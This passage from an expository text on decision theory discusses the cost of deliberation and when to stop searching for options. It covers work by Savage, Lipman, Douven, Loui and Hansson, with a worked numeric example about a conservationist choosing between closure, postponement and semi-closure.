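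Savage recognized part of the difficulty in 1967. He pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) argues that the regress need not be a paradox. Suppose a man can either take $100 or bet that a given 500-digit number is not prime, winning $200 if he is right. He knows the rule but not the answer, so he could also work it out. He may not know how long his computer would take, so he could first read about algorithms, or look for a good book on them. Lipman starts with the man's ordinary options and adds every way he could reduce his uncertainty about them. Lipman then adds the man's uncertainty about those methods,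 the ways of reducing that uncertainty, and so on.

Lipman proves that this process eventually reaches a fixed point, where another round adds nothing, provided that no single computation reveals too much. Reaching it generally takes more rounds than an ordinary infinite sequence contains. At the fixed point, the model includes all the man's uncertainty about each of his options and every method he has for resolving it. Lipman then assumes that he chooses whatever seems best to him. The man doesn't work through the rounds himself; the theorist uses them to construct a model of him.

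The theorem shows that an economist can consistently describe a person with limited reasoning as choosing the best way to decide, but it is much less useful to that person. Lipman says the result does not show how to construct the final model, and it takes her perceptions as given, however inaccurate. If the conservationist has never thought of calling an entomologist, the theorem will not help her think of it. Lipman also notes that no procedure in the model can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so she can never be sure in advance that her way of deciding is good.

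Douven (2002), in *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, begins by objecting that standard theory takes a person's options as given. This leaves out facts that often affect how we judge a decision. For instance, most people would judge the conservationist differently if she had overlooked the chemical after a month of research than if she had never looked. Douven argues that a recognisably Bayesian theory can take such facts into account. But to judge whether she should have deliberated further, we still need some view of what further deliberation was likely to produce.

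Another reply is that she doesn't need to justify stopping before she stops. In *Defeasible Decisions*, Loui (2013) treats decision analysis as defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until a better argument defeats it, and says that the regress can then end. On this view, her case for spraying is good enough to act on unless she has an actual argument against it. The possibility that another hour's thought might produce one does not count. This describes how people usually stop, but someone who has thought for only thirty seconds could use the same defense.

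A more practical reason to stop is that the stakes often shrink as the questions become more abstract. In the satisficing example, a searcher with an aspiration level of 70 did only 1.7 worse than she would have with the ideal level of 80. Finding the ideal level is therefore worth at most 1.7 to her, and deciding whether to look for it is worth still less. A rough rule is good enough as long as her model of the search is roughly right.

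If the model is badly wrong, the loss has no such limit. Suppose no new method could be worth more than 80, and every value below that is equally likely. Someone who insists on 80 will search forever, when she should have stopped once she found a method worth about 62. A fixed budget or Simon's advice to lower the aspiration level after repeated failures would prevent this. People can also stop too early. The students in Gettys's parking experiment badly underestimated how many good ideas they had missed, so any calculation based on their estimates would have undervalued another search.

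### Closing an unfinished list

A decision-maker who suspects that a better option exists can sometimes act and keep searching. Hansson distinguishes three ways to deal with an unfinished list of options, using nuclear waste disposal as his example. Closure means picking a known method and treating the matter as settled, although someone may discover a safer method the year after the waste is buried. Active postponement means keeping the waste in temporary storage while looking for a better method. Semi-closure means burying the waste so that people can retrieve it, and continuing to look. Semi-closure makes sense only if the preliminary decision is reversible.

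Hansson offers five questions to help choose among them.

| Question | A yes counts against |
|---|---|
| Do all the available options have serious drawbacks? | Closure |
| Does the problem get worse with time? | Active postponement |
| Is the best reversible option much worse than the best option overall? | Semi-closure |
| Is the search for new options costly? | Active postponement and semi-closure |
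| Is there a substantial risk that nobody will follow through on the search? | Semi-closure and, especially, active postponement |

He does not think people can generally answer these questions before they compare the options themselves. The conservationist, for example, cannot undo the release of a moth once it has bred, but she can stop uprooting cactus at any time. How much she would give up by keeping the issue open depends on what each method is worth.

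Suppose her best option is worth 82 but is irreversible, and her best reversible option is worth 78. Searching further lowers her utility by 1 and has a 0.4 chance of finding a method worth 95. Postponing the decision while she searches lowers her utility by another 5, because the cactus spreads. Closure is worth 82, and active postponement is worth 0.6 × 82 + 0.4 × 95 − 1 − 5 = 81.2. If she can switch methods later without losing utility, semi-closure is worth 0.6 × 82 + 0.4 × 95 − 1 = 86.2, because she can still move to the option worth 82 when the search fails.

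Semi-closure is therefore the best of the three if she keeps searching. But once the uprooting is under way, she may never search or switch, and she will then end with the option worth 78. If she is only 40 per cent likely to follow through, semi-closure is worth 81.3 and she would do better to settle the matter now. Semi-closure is the best choice only if she is at least 49 per cent likely to follow through, and she can make that more likely by booking an expert before she starts digging.
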